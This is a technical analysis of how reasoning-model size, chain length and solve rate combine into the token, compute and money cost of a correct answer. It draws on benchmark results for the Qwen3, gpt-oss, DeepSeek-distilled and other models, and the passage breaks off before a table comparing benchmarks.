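| Models | Questions | Size (billion parameters) | Average tokens | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Basic arithmetic | 0.6 to 32 | 3,163 to 2,846 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 | Easy | 1.7 to 235 | 1,519 to 1,632 | 0.01 |
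| Qwen3 | Hard | 1.7 to 235 | 13,072 to 12,057 | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss | Easy | 20 to 120 | 467 to 154 | −0.62 |
| gpt-oss | Hard | 20 to 120 | 8,937 to 4,968 | −0.33 |
| Phi-4 reasoning models | Basic arithmetic | 3.8 to 14 | 3,172 to 6,066 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 | Maths, code and science | 9 to 397 | 116,222 to 26,178 | −0.39 |

The arithmetic results come from *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models solved newly generated problems from 14 simple tasks, such as sorting a list, adding it up or finding its median. Most of the list tasks used 8 to 64 numbers. Accuracy rose from 50% for the smallest model to 87% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 84% at 32 billion, while output stayed between about 2,850 and 3,600 tokens.

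This is better evidence for a null result than the distilled models provide. A straight-line fit through all six models gives an exponent of −0.01, with a 95% margin of about 0.08, so token savings of more than about 6% each time model size doubles seem unlikely. The averages also include wrong answers, which are usually longer. Because the larger models make fewer mistakes, their average should have fallen even if right answers stayed the same length. It didn't, so the larger models may write slightly longer right answers.

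Aggarwal and colleagues compared Qwen3 models on easy and hard questions. For the easy set, they had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick write questions on 72 subjects, kept those it answered correctly in all eight attempts, and added the easiest problems from MATH. For the hard set, they used 11 kinds of generated puzzle from Reasoning Gym and 60 competition problems.

Across the whole easy set, output barely changed with model size. On the general-knowledge part, it rose from about 750 tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to about 950 for the largest, 235-billion-parameter model, although accuracy hardly improved above 8 billion parameters. On the hard set, the largest model wrote 8% fewer tokens than the smallest and solved 55.5% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for the smallest. The paper also gives a second set of token counts for the hard questions, which shows a 34% drop. Even with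 that drop, token count scales with parameter count to the power of only about −0.09.

In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family, the larger model used a third as many tokens as the smaller one on easy questions and 44% fewer on hard ones, and it was at least as accurate on both. But the larger of Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models used almost twice as many tokens as the smaller one on basic arithmetic, with an accuracy of 72% against 70%. With only two models in each family, we can't separate the effect of size from other changes the developers made.

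### The fall in Qwen3.5

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 problems later extended to 2026 models, shows the most striking saving. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 116,222 tokens and solved 21.5% of the problems, while the 397-billion-parameter model averaged 26,178 tokens and solved 67.5%. Du and colleagues call the long, unproductive chains of small models an "overthinking tax".

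The two models between them make the picture less tidy:

| Qwen3.5 model | Active parameters per token | Average tokens | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 116,222 | 21.5% |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 43,364 | 46.0% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 23,554 | 53.5% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 26,178 | 67.5% |

Output stops falling at 122 billion parameters. Most of the reduction comes from the first step, from 9 to 35 billion parameters, and it's debatable whether that step is an increase in size. The 35-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, whereas the smallest model uses all 9 billion. Du and colleagues measure the size of such models by the geometric mean of total and active parameters, which is about 10 billion for the 35-billion-parameter model. By that measure, the two models are almost the same size, yet the smallest writes 2.7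 times as many tokens.

The benchmark's design also tends to enlarge the gap. Du and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token where the provider allowed it, which sends small reasoning models into loops much more often than large ones. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 200,282 tokens on the mathematics problems and solved 9% of them, which looks more like a failure to stop than inefficient reasoning. They also selected problems on which a set of reference models differed most in output length, which helps show differences in wordiness but makes them larger than on typical problems.

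The smaller model's higher failure rate explains only part of the gap in token use. The smaller model is wrong 78.5% of the time, and the larger one 32.5%. If right answers used no tokens and wrong answers were equally long for both models, the smaller model would average 2.4 times as many tokens as the larger one. The difference in failure rates alone can't produce a larger ratio if wrong answers are, on average, at least as long as right ones. The measured ratio is 4.4, so the smaller model must also write longer right answers, longer wrong answers, or both.

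### Why stronger models should need fewer steps

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger models to use fewer tokens. In *When More is Less* (2025), Wu and colleagues predict that every task has an optimal chain length, which shrinks as models get stronger. A simplified version of their argument follows.

Suppose a task takes T elementary operations, and a model spreads them over k written steps, so that each step covers T/k operations. A step can go wrong in two ways. There is a fixed risk ε per step, for instance of miscopying a number. There is also a risk of doing too much at once, which we can take to be (T/(kM))², where M is the model's strength. The expected number of errors in the whole chain is then

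k × ε + T² / (k × M²)

The first term grows with the number of steps and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best number of steps:

k* = T / (M × √ε)

The number of steps needed is proportional to the number of operations in the task and inversely proportional to the model's strength. This table shows the solve rates for a task with 100 operations and ε = 0.001, assuming errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong.

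| Steps | Solve rate, M = 100 | Solve rate, M = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 95% |
| 16 | 92% | 97% |
| 32 | 94% | 96% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |

The weaker model does best with about 32 steps and the stronger one with about 16. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* finds the same kind of inverse relationship, but uses the number of task dimensions a model captures instead of M.

In the simplified theory, the expected number of errors at the best number of steps is 2T√ε/M. The solve rate therefore falls exponentially with task size, with a decay scale ν proportional to M. At a fixed instance size, the best chain length should then be inversely proportional to ν. On addition, ν grows about 14-fold from the smallest distilled model to the largest, so the best chain should be about 14 times shorter, but the fitted output is only 1.7 times shorter. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters,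 however, output falls by a factor of 4.6 while ν grows by a factor of 2.5, so the reduction is larger than the theory predicts.

This mismatch is less of a problem for the theory than it looks, because the theory gives the *best* length, which may differ from the length a model writes. In the table, the stronger model's solve rate drops by less than one percentage point if it writes 32 steps instead of 16. Training that rewards only correct answers would therefore give both lengths almost the same reward.

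Distillation puts even less pressure on the students to reach their own best length, because all five were trained to imitate steps sized to suit DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The theory also assumes that a model learns to merge steps when it is able to, but the small transformers in He and colleagues' tracking experiments didn't.

The other assumption is that a model's strength grows with its parameter count. This seems reasonable on average, but the exponent linking the two would have to come from experiments like those on the decay scale, and it is close to zero on some tasks.

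### Rewards for short answers

Laber and colleagues suggest two reasons why larger models might not use fewer tokens. One is that solving a problem takes a certain number of operations, which limits how short the text can be. This probably doesn't explain the distilled models' results, since even the most concise of them writes well over twice as much on addition as writing out the sums requires.

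There is much better evidence for the other suggestion, that training doesn't reward brevity. Du and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student further reinforcement learning with a length penalty that was stricter on easy problems. Its average output on their benchmark fell from 41,415 to 23,671 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%. So the model could learn to leave out a lot of unnecessary text without gaining any parameters.

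Even an instruction can affect token use more than model size does. When Aggarwal and colleagues told three Qwen3 models not to overthink, output on easy questions fell by 23% with no loss of accuracy. Increasing model size from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters had changed output on those questions by 7%.

Shim and colleagues' results let us check whether larger models keep their advantage when training rewards shorter outputs. They compared several methods of further training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. LASER rewards a model for keeping to a target length, and AdaptThink teaches it to skip the chain of thought when it can. Their own method, When2Think, gives correct answers a bonus that shrinks as the output gets longer, especially on problems that are easy for a reference model. The average output lengths on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 are as follows.

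| Further training | 1.5B tokens | 7B tokens | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,195 | 7,266 | −49% |
| LASER | 8,425 | 5,563 | −34% |
| When2Think | 10,236 | 7,855 | −23% |
| AdaptThink | 5,806 | 6,682 | +15% |

The gap in token use between the two sizes shrinks under every method, and with AdaptThink it reverses. In every case, the larger model still solves 13 to 23 percentage points more of the problems within three attempts. The shrinking gap suggests that much of the 7-billion-parameter model's original advantage in token use came from waste in the smaller model, which further training can remove. The test covers only one exam and two model sizes, and the methods also affect accuracy differently.

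Rewards for brevity may also explain the large differences between model families. In Du and colleagues' benchmark, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters averaged 3,776 tokens, while Qwen3.6 with 27 billion averaged 55,329, about 15 times as many. Qwen3.6 solved 52% of the problems and Gemma 41.5%, so some of the extra text may have been useful. Average output fell from 28,582 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,481 for Opus 4.7, with nearly the same accuracy. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model, so we can't use this comparison to measure the effect of parameter count. The same is true of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

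### Reconciling the results

Laber and colleagues count only correct answers, which tends to hide the token savings from larger models because it makes weak models look concise. Averages over all answers tend to overstate the savings, because small models fail more often and their failures are long. The true effect of model size on the length of a typical chain probably lies between the two estimates. If so, correcting for these biases would move Laber and colleagues' estimates for addition towards a saving and shrink the savings for Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss.

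Question difficulty has no consistent effect on how many tokens larger models save. Among the distilled models, the saving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters grows steadily with difficulty, possibly because the smallest model is too weak for AIME problems and rambles, whereas a model that can solve them writes in a more settled way. The gpt-oss models show a larger saving on easy questions than on hard ones, and Qwen3 shows little saving on either. The hard set in OptimalThinkingBench also favours small models somewhat, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only tasks on which the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning beat the largest Qwen3 model without it.

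Training is the most plausible source of the remaining disagreement. The Qwen3 models vary little in output length, as we would expect if their developer trained them similarly. If the smaller models learned partly from a larger model's outputs, which is common practice, they may also have copied its output length. A flat trend could therefore reflect a writing style shared within a family, and a falling trend could reflect training that affected the sizes differently. We could not tell from either trend how short a chain each model could write while remaining accurate.

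### The comparison that would decide it

The useful experiment that needs the least compute would run the six smaller Qwen3 models on Laber and colleagues' four tasks. All six come from one developer, which removes most of the confusion over base models. The estimate of γ would also be much more precise. Six models are enough for a margin below 0.1 if the scatter matches that of the Qwen3 models on arithmetic. With the scatter of the five distilled models on addition, reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 30 models, with sizes spread as widely as those of the five.

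The experimenter should report the average length of correct answers and of all finished runs, using one tokenizer for all the text. On lists short enough for every model to solve nearly always, the two averages would be nearly equal, so counting only correct answers would make little difference. On longer lists, the answer would lie between the results from the two averages. If γ were close to zero for both, that would be good evidence that size alone doesn't make models more concise in ordinary use.

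Testing whether larger models *can* be more concise would require further reinforcement learning on the same six models under two rewards, one for correctness alone and one that also penalizes length. The experimenter would increase the length penalty until each model's accuracy began to drop, then compare the lengths at that point. The theory of optimal chain length predicts that larger models would have shorter chains. If the lengths were equal across sizes, either the theory would be wrong about these tasks or larger models would be unable to use their extra strength to merge steps.

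## Combining solve rate and length into the cost of a correct answer

A user who can check answers and retry pays for every failed run as well as the successful one. The solve rate determines how many runs this takes on average, and the output length determines how much each run costs.

### When answers can be checked

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each run, the runs are independent, and checking an answer is free. The first success takes 1/p runs on average, so 1/p − 1 of them fail. If correct runs average L_c tokens and failed runs average L_w, then

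tokens per correct answer = L_c + (1/p − 1) × L_w = (average length of all runs) / p

A model that solves 25% of problems, with 4,000 tokens per correct run and 6,000 per failed run, needs an average of 4,000 + 3 × 6,000 = 22,000 tokens per correct answer. If checking each run takes c tokens, that adds c/p tokens per correct answer, where p is the solve rate.

The formula assumes that every problem has the same p. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its solve rate is 50%, so the formula predicts two runs per correct answer. Rerunning every problem until it is solved would take an average of (1.1 + 10)/2, or about 5.6, runs per problem. The formula still gives the right cost per correct answer for a user who runs each problem once and keeps the correct answers.

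### A worked example on addition

Laber and colleagues assess solve rate and output length separately and leave how the two interact to future work. We calculated the figures below from their fitted values for addition at temperature 0.6, assuming that the solve rate starts at 100% and decays to zero and that failed runs are as long as correct ones.

For the 7-billion-parameter model and lists of 100 numbers, the fitted length is 3,301 × (100/118)^0.68, or about 2,950 tokens. The solve rate is e^(−100/67), or 22.5%. Dividing the length by the solve rate gives about 13,100 tokens per correct answer. The last column of the table converts tokens to operations, counting two operations per parameter for each token.

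| List length | Model | Solve rate | Tokens per run | Tokens per correct answer | Trillion operations per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7B | 22% | 2,950 | 13,100 | 180 |
| 100 | 32B | 62% | 3,900 | 6,300 | 400 |
| 100 | 70B | 76% | 8,400 | 11,000 | 1,540 |
| 300 | 7B | 1.1% | 6,200 | 549,000 | 7,700 |
| 300 | 32B | 24% | 9,400 | 39,000 | 2,500 |
| 300 | 70B | 44% | 14,000 | 32,000 | 4,500 |

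The 32-billion-parameter model uses the fewest tokens per correct answer on lists of 100 numbers, and the 70-billion model uses the fewest on lists of 300. The 7-billion model uses the least arithmetic per correct answer at 100 numbers, and the 32-billion model uses the least at 300. The 70-billion model would start to use the least arithmetic at a little over 500 numbers, just past the longest lists in the experiment.

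The switches happen because the number of runs grows exponentially with n, while the cost of each run grows only as a power of n. If we ignore the small difference in length exponents, a larger model becomes cheaper at about

n = ln(cost ratio per run) / (1/ν_small − 1/ν_large)

At a list length of 118, a run of the 32-billion-parameter model takes 6.2 times the arithmetic of a run of the 7-billion-parameter model. With this ratio, the formula puts the switch to the larger model at n ≈ 178, and the full calculation puts it at 184. The ratio enters the formula only as a logarithm, so doubling the larger model's arithmetic per token would delay the switch by only about 70 numbers.

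Because of the exponential, a weak model also needs far more tokens to solve a long problem in one piece than in parts. The 7-billion-parameter model needs 549,000 tokens for a correct sum of 300 numbers, but only about 39,000 for three correct sums of 100, if each part can be checked. Splitting the list this way also takes less than a quarter of the computation the 32-billion-parameter model needs for the whole list.

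### Longer failures and lucky guesses

If failed runs are twice as long as correct ones, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 23,300 tokens per correct answer at n = 100 and 1.1 million at n = 300. The model that needs the least arithmetic per correct answer stays the same at both sizes. It would also stay the same if failed runs were even longer, as long as the ratio of failed to correct run length is the same for all three models.

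The result at n = 100 is more fragile if only the small model has very long failures. The 7-billion-parameter model loses its advantage once its failed runs average about 7,500 tokens, 2.5 times the length of its correct ones. That would happen if about 6% of its failures ran to the 75,000-token cap and the rest were as long as correct runs. This is quite possible because small reasoning models are prone to looping, and it can be checked in the logs.

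At n = 300, a guessing floor of 3% would make the 7-billion model the cheapest again, but guessing can't produce a floor that high on this task. Sums of 300 such numbers have a standard deviation of about 500, so even the best single guess is right less than 0.1% of the time. However, 100 lists per size are too few to distinguish a solve rate of 1% from one of 3%, since a model with a true rate of 3% would solve at most one list about a fifth of the time. The 549,000 could therefore be too high by a factor of three, as could the cost estimate for any model that nearly always fails.

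The calculation makes no sense for brackets and parity, because anyone who can check a yes-or-no answer already knows the right one. Guessing gives a solve rate of 50%, so every model would need at most about two runs on average, and the smallest would often appear to use the fewest tokens per correct answer.

### When nobody can check

Without a check, the user can't tell which run succeeded, so retrying doesn't guarantee a correct answer, no matter how many runs they make. The choice of model then depends on the solve rate, the operations per run, and the harm done by a wrong answer. On lists of 100 numbers, the 70-billion-parameter model's solve rate is about 13.5 percentage points higher than the 32-billion-parameter model's, but it uses 920 trillion more operations per question. The larger model is worthwhile if avoiding one wrong sum is worth more than 920/0.135 ≈ 6,800 trillion operations,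 or about 27 runs of the smaller model.

Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several runs, can partly make up for not knowing which answers are correct. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, three votes raise the solve rate to 65% and five raise it to 68%. Three attempts would reach 94% if a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time, three votes lower the solve rate to 35%. Voting works better on open-ended questions, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with a minority of the votes.

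The difference between voting and checking also appears in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents organise scattered information into hierarchies. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by majority vote used three times the tokens and raised the average score by 0.5 points. Using the reference answer to pick the best run for each task raised it by 4.5 points. Most of the possible gain from extra runs therefore depended on knowing which run was best.

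A chain's length gives some information about whether its answer is correct. In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), choosing the shortest of several chains for the same question raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing at random, depending on the model. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. A user could therefore run several chains in parallel, take the first to finish and stop the others, which also saves tokens. This rule would fail on problems where a short chain means the model gave up.

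### Splitting efficiency into its parts

Kaiser and colleagues use the inverse of this cost, the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. They split it exactly into average length and the two factors of the solve rate, completion and correctness among finished runs:

correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × (completion rate × correctness given completion) / average length

Efficiency is the product of three parts, so the logarithm of the efficiency ratio between two models is the sum of three terms, one for each part. Kaiser and colleagues compute efficiency by dividing total correct answers by total tokens. Averaging a separate ratio for each question would give too much weight to short, lucky successes.

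These are their results for four models on the CogniLoad puzzles. The last column is 1,000 divided by their efficiency figure.

| Model | Completion rate | Correct when complete | Average tokens | Correct per 1,000 tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 91% | 5,869 | 0.153 | 6,600 |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% | 6,897 | 0.134 | 7,500 |
| o4-mini | 98% | 78% | 6,232 | 0.123 | 8,100 |
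| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 97% | 14,416 | 0.052 | 19,200 |

GPT-5 solves more puzzles than o3 (92% against 89%), but its runs are 18% longer, so it gives 12% fewer correct answers per token. A user who can check answers and retry would prefer o3 on this measure, though someone with only one attempt would probably prefer GPT-5.

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost equal solve rates, but o4-mini gives about 2.3 times as many correct answers per token. Relative to o4-mini, Gemini's lower completion rate multiplies its correct answers per token by 0.79, its higher correctness by 1.24, and its longer runs by 0.43. The first two factors nearly cancel, so almost the whole gap comes from length.

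In Kaiser and colleagues' comparison of Gemini with o3, Gemini's extra tokens per unit of work lower the logarithm of its efficiency by 0.98, while its completion rate lowers it by 0.24. These figures don't support their claim that running out of tokens is Gemini's dominant loss. Unfinished runs are the longest and raise Gemini's average length, but its finished runs still average about 11,900 tokens, nearly twice o4-mini's overall average.

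The split is accounting and doesn't predict what an intervention would do. Raising the token limit, for example, would change all three parts. The split is still useful for deciding what to test next, because a model that rarely finishes needs a different remedy from one that finishes but answers incorrectly.

### Tokens, arithmetic, hardware and money

Ranking models by tokens can give a different order than ranking them by price. Kaiser and colleagues paid $56 to run GPT-5 on about 1,400 puzzles and $57 to run o3. GPT-5 was therefore cheaper per correct answer, at 4.3 cents against 4.6 cents for o3, the reverse of their order by tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $307, or about 29 cents per correct answer, and o4-mini cost $23, or about 2 cents. These two models differ 13-fold in money but only 2.4-fold in tokens.

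The disagreement is even larger for the distilled DeepSeek models. This table combines Kaiser and colleagues' efficiency figures with the hardware time they recorded on CogniLoad.

| Model | Solve rate | Tokens per correct answer | Trillion operations per correct answer | Card-minutes per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19% | 79,000 | 240 | 39 |
| 7B | 26% | 26,000 | 360 | 7.8 |
| 32B | 51% | 12,500 | 800 | 2.7 |
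| 70B | 58% | 8,000 | 1,100 | 1.9 |

The smallest model uses the least arithmetic per correct answer but the most hardware time, by a wide margin. The hardware figures probably reflect the set-up more than the models. The smallest model generated about 33 tokens per second on each card and the largest about 68, although each token from the largest takes 47 times as much arithmetic, so the cards running the small model must have been mostly idle. The arithmetic figures overstate the small model's efficiency, since some of its correct answers are probably guesses.

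The token count also leaves out the cost of long contexts. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so later tokens cost more. Ellis-Mohr, Hartman and Varshney (2026), in *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models*, model the energy for a chain of Ω tokens as

energy = a × Ω + b × Ω²

where *a* grows with the number of parameters and *b* with the number of layers and the width of the model's internal vectors. If the two terms are equal at 50,000 tokens, a chain of that length costs twice what a simple token count suggests, and a chain of 10,000 tokens costs 1.2 times as much. Weak models that write long chains would therefore be more expensive than the worked example implies.

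Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also simulated a small and a large model on tasks of increasing difficulty. The small model used less energy and time on easy tasks, and the large model used less of both on hard ones. On tasks in between, the small model was slower but used less energy. The switch matches the pattern in the addition example, but it comes from assumed formulas for how success depends on model size and length, so it isn't independent evidence about real models.

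A larger model can also be less slow than its parameter count suggests. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, timed vision-language models on a single graphics card. The 8-billion-parameter model generated 47 tokens per second and the 2-billion one 62, so each token took only about 1.3 times as long despite four times the parameters. The larger model finished 128 tokens in 2.7 seconds, while the smaller one took 4.1 seconds for 256. A larger model that writes half as much can therefore answer a single user faster. When a provider serves many users on each card, it uses more of the card's arithmetic capacity, so the parameter count matters more.

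### One long chain or many short ones

A fixed number of tokens can go into one long chain or several short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed problems where short chains are nearly useless. The model gets a list of connections between nodes, a starting node and two possible targets, and must say which target is connected to the starting node. The targets lie in separate, identical halves of the graph.

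In the simplest case, each half is a single path of length L. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a chain of thought can only look up the neighbours of one node at a time. With L − 1 lookups, it can follow the path to the end and always be right. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, because it can't connect the start to either target. A majority vote over any number of these shorter chains is also right half the time.

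In a second kind of graph, the chain must choose at each of d intersections between a short path and one twice as long. In a simplified version where the chain can only move forwards, a budget equal to the shortest route works only if every choice is right, which has probability 1/2^d, or about one in 1,000 with ten intersections. A budget twice as large always works. With a perfect check, short chains would therefore use about 500 times as many tokens per correct answer as one long chain. Without a check, raising the accuracy to two thirds by voting would take roughly 200,000 short chains, because nearly every vote is a random guess.

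Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a version of this without the simplification, in which the number of chains needed for a majority vote grows exponentially with d. The proof depends on their assumption about lookups, but they found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on the task and in the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. In both, over some range of chain lengths, slightly shorter chains meant that many more were needed to reach the same accuracy.

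Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite on mathematics and programming questions, where independent attempts did better than sequential attempts in which the model could see its earlier answers. They tested Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models and considered three explanations for the gap: the way the answers are combined, the longer context, and a lack of exploration. The evidence pointed mainly to the last, that a model tries fewer new approaches when it can see its earlier answers.

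The two results are compatible because "sequential" means something different in each. Mirtaheri and colleagues compare a chain that is long enough to finish the work with chains that are too short. Gu and colleagues compare fresh attempts with repeated attempts that build on one another. Together, the results suggest giving each chain enough room to finish, then using any remaining tokens for independent chains. Independent chains also use less energy per token, because splitting 50,000 tokens into five chains cuts the quadratic part of the energy by a factor of five.

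Good feedback can make later attempts more useful. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues gave models feedback from a critic that knew the right answer but didn't reveal it. OpenAI's o1 gained more from this feedback than from independent attempts with a perfect check. GPT-4o gained more from feedback on easy route-planning problems but more from independent attempts on AIME 2025. They suggest that GPT-4o, which acted as its own critic, was worse at finding the flaws in a mathematical solution.

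### More tokens or a larger model

In the addition example, running a smaller model more times saves arithmetic on short lists but not on long ones. At n = 100, the 7-billion-parameter model needs an average of 4.4 runs to get a correct answer, compared with 1.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but still uses less than half the arithmetic. At n = 300, the smaller model needs 88 runs and the larger one needs 4.

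The best-known result on this trade-off comes from Snell and colleagues (2024). According to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), a paper on chip design, they found that extra computing at answer time let a small model outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model could partly solve. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on mathematics benchmarks. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), cautions that such gains depend on the task and on the method used to search for or verify answers.

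Balachandran and colleagues gave ordinary models five attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-4o from 48.1% to 74.2%, close to the 77.7% that the best reasoning model averaged with one attempt. The GPQA result is weak evidence that extra attempts can replace reasoning, because each question has four answer options and five random guesses scored the same way would reach 76%. On 3SAT, a logic puzzle where guessing rarely works, five attempts raised GPT-4o from 13.0% to 35.1%, while o3-mini averaged 96.1% with one.

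If GPT-4o had the same 13% chance on every 3SAT puzzle, five attempts would have solved 50% of them. It solved fewer, which suggests that it had almost no chance on many of the puzzles and that extra attempts would rarely help on those.

A larger model can use both fewer tokens and less arithmetic per correct answer. Du and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer, while the 397-billion-parameter model used about 39,000. The larger model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, so it also needed about one-seventh as much arithmetic. However, it needs far more memory, and the small model's reasoning chains were unusually long on this benchmark.

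The best model can also depend on the token budget. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which used problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B did better than OpenAI's gpt-oss models at shorter lengths, but the gpt-oss models overtook them at larger budgets. A comparison at a single token cap would have shown only one of these rankings. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at around 48,000 tokens, while the others kept improving up to their limits.

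### Where extra tokens help

If answers can be checked, a second attempt helps only when the first fails and the second succeeds. At a solve rate of p, this happens with probability p × (1 − p). The second attempt adds 25 percentage points at a solve rate of 50% but only 9 at 10% or 90%. Extra attempts are therefore most useful on problems the model solves some of the time.

Something similar seems to hold for the length of a single chain. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to mathematics questions from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by solve rate and compared answers of different lengths to the same question. On questions with solve rates between 25% and 75%, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and was lower for shorter and longer answers. On easier and harder questions,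 length made little difference to accuracy.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because accuracy has little room to vary on questions with a solve rate near zero or 100%. The comparison also doesn't show that changing the length would change the result, so He and colleagues trained models with a reward for shorter answers. As answers got shorter, accuracy improved on many of the partly solvable questions and changed little on the hardest ones. This is better evidence of how length affects accuracy, and it contradicts the common assumption that harder questions should always get more tokens.

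Balachandran and colleagues found the same limit on hard problems. They gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at route-planning problems, with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer. Its solve rate rose from 42% to 95% on the easy set but barely improved on the hard set. Even the easy problems must have varied widely in hardness for GPT-4o, because if each attempt had a 42% chance on every problem, 256 attempts would have solved nearly all of them.

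Several results suggest that longer chains also bring diminishing returns. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 60 AIME problems with different token budgets. The last column shows the extra tokens per additional correct answer, compared with the previous row, assuming that every run uses its full budget.

| Token budget | Solve rate | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
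|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 15,600 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 23,000 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 54,000 |

A correct answer takes the fewest tokens on average at the 500-token budget, about 1,800, compared with 12,000 at the largest budget in the table. But the short budget mostly solves the easy problems, and retrying at 500 tokens won't solve a problem that needs 5,000. For the harder problems, the relevant figure is the marginal number of tokens per additional correct answer, shown in the last column. The last budget increase solves only about two more of the 60 problems, so its marginal figure of 54,000 is very rough.

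Effort settings follow the same pattern. Wei et al. cite DeepSeek's figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where increasing the effort from 25 to 100 raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Each additional correct answer therefore took about 16 times as many tokens as one low-effort run. That can be worthwhile for a proof or a bug fix, but using high effort on every question would waste most of the extra tokens.

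Models don't reliably use more tokens on the problems where more tokens help. In Du and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's models often used large and highly variable numbers of tokens on problems they almost never solved. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found several AIME problems on which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with chain length up to a point and then fell.

He and colleagues try to correct this in training. For each question, their method compares the shorter half of the sampled answers with the longer half and rewards shorter or longer answers, depending on which half was more accurate. If the two halves are equally accurate, length doesn't affect the reward. After training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used up to 37% fewer tokens. Across the models, the method raised the solve rate on a 2026 mathematics competition by up to 4 percentage points over the same training without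 a length reward.

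## Judging what controlled tasks show about other problems

Laber and colleagues measured solve rate and output length on four small tasks and drew the broad conclusion that simply making models larger has limits as a way to build more capable AI. They also call it an open question how well their findings carry over to other models and tasks. That depends on how much doing a long addition has in common with writing a proof, writing a program or making a diagnosis.

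### What the simple tasks leave out

For addition, bracket checking, parity and index lookup, the experimenter knows the right answer and the number of steps, can generate as many new instances as needed, and can make them harder by raising n. Laber and colleagues also chose these tasks because each has an efficient algorithm, so a model never has to guess or search through possible solutions. A model that fails has usually made a mistake in a procedure it knows.

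On most hard problems, much of the work is finding the procedure. A programmer looking for a bug doesn't know how many steps the fix will take, may need facts that aren't in the code, and can lose an hour on an approach that doesn't work. Unlike a chain of thought for adding a list of numbers, a chain of thought for such a problem includes dead ends, so its length depends partly on how early the model tries the right approach.

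Boolean satisfiability (SAT) keeps most of the advantages of a controlled task but requires search. A SAT problem consists of conditions, called clauses, on a set of true-or-false variables, and the task is to determine whether any assignment meets all of them. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 500 such problems from the results of 32 models. The rank correlation between difficulty and the number of clauses was only 0.56, even though the number of clauses ranged from 4 to 45. Some of the scatter must be noise in the difficulty estimates, but two SAT problems with 45 clauses can also differ a lot in difficulty, whereas two lists of 45 numbers are about equally hard to add. A plot of solve rate against the number of clauses would therefore average over easy and hard problems of the same size.

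The same study shows that a finding can depend on the domain. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how direct a path models' internal states took as they wrote, after removing the effect of chain length. On programming problems, harder problems were associated with more direct paths in six reasoning models (a median correlation of 0.41) but not in comparable ordinary models (−0.04). On SAT, the two groups had similar correlations, at 0.26 and 0.24, so an experiment on SAT alone would have missed the difference.

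### Do results carry over between benchmarks?

Kaiser and colleagues ran the same 14 open-weight models on four benchmarks: the CogniLoad puzzles, GSM8K's grade-school word problems, ProofWriter's logical proofs and ZebraLogic's logic grids. This table gives the rank correlation between the models' results on each pair of benchmarks. The last column uses the ratio the researchers use to test whether tokens per unit of work fall on larger problems.

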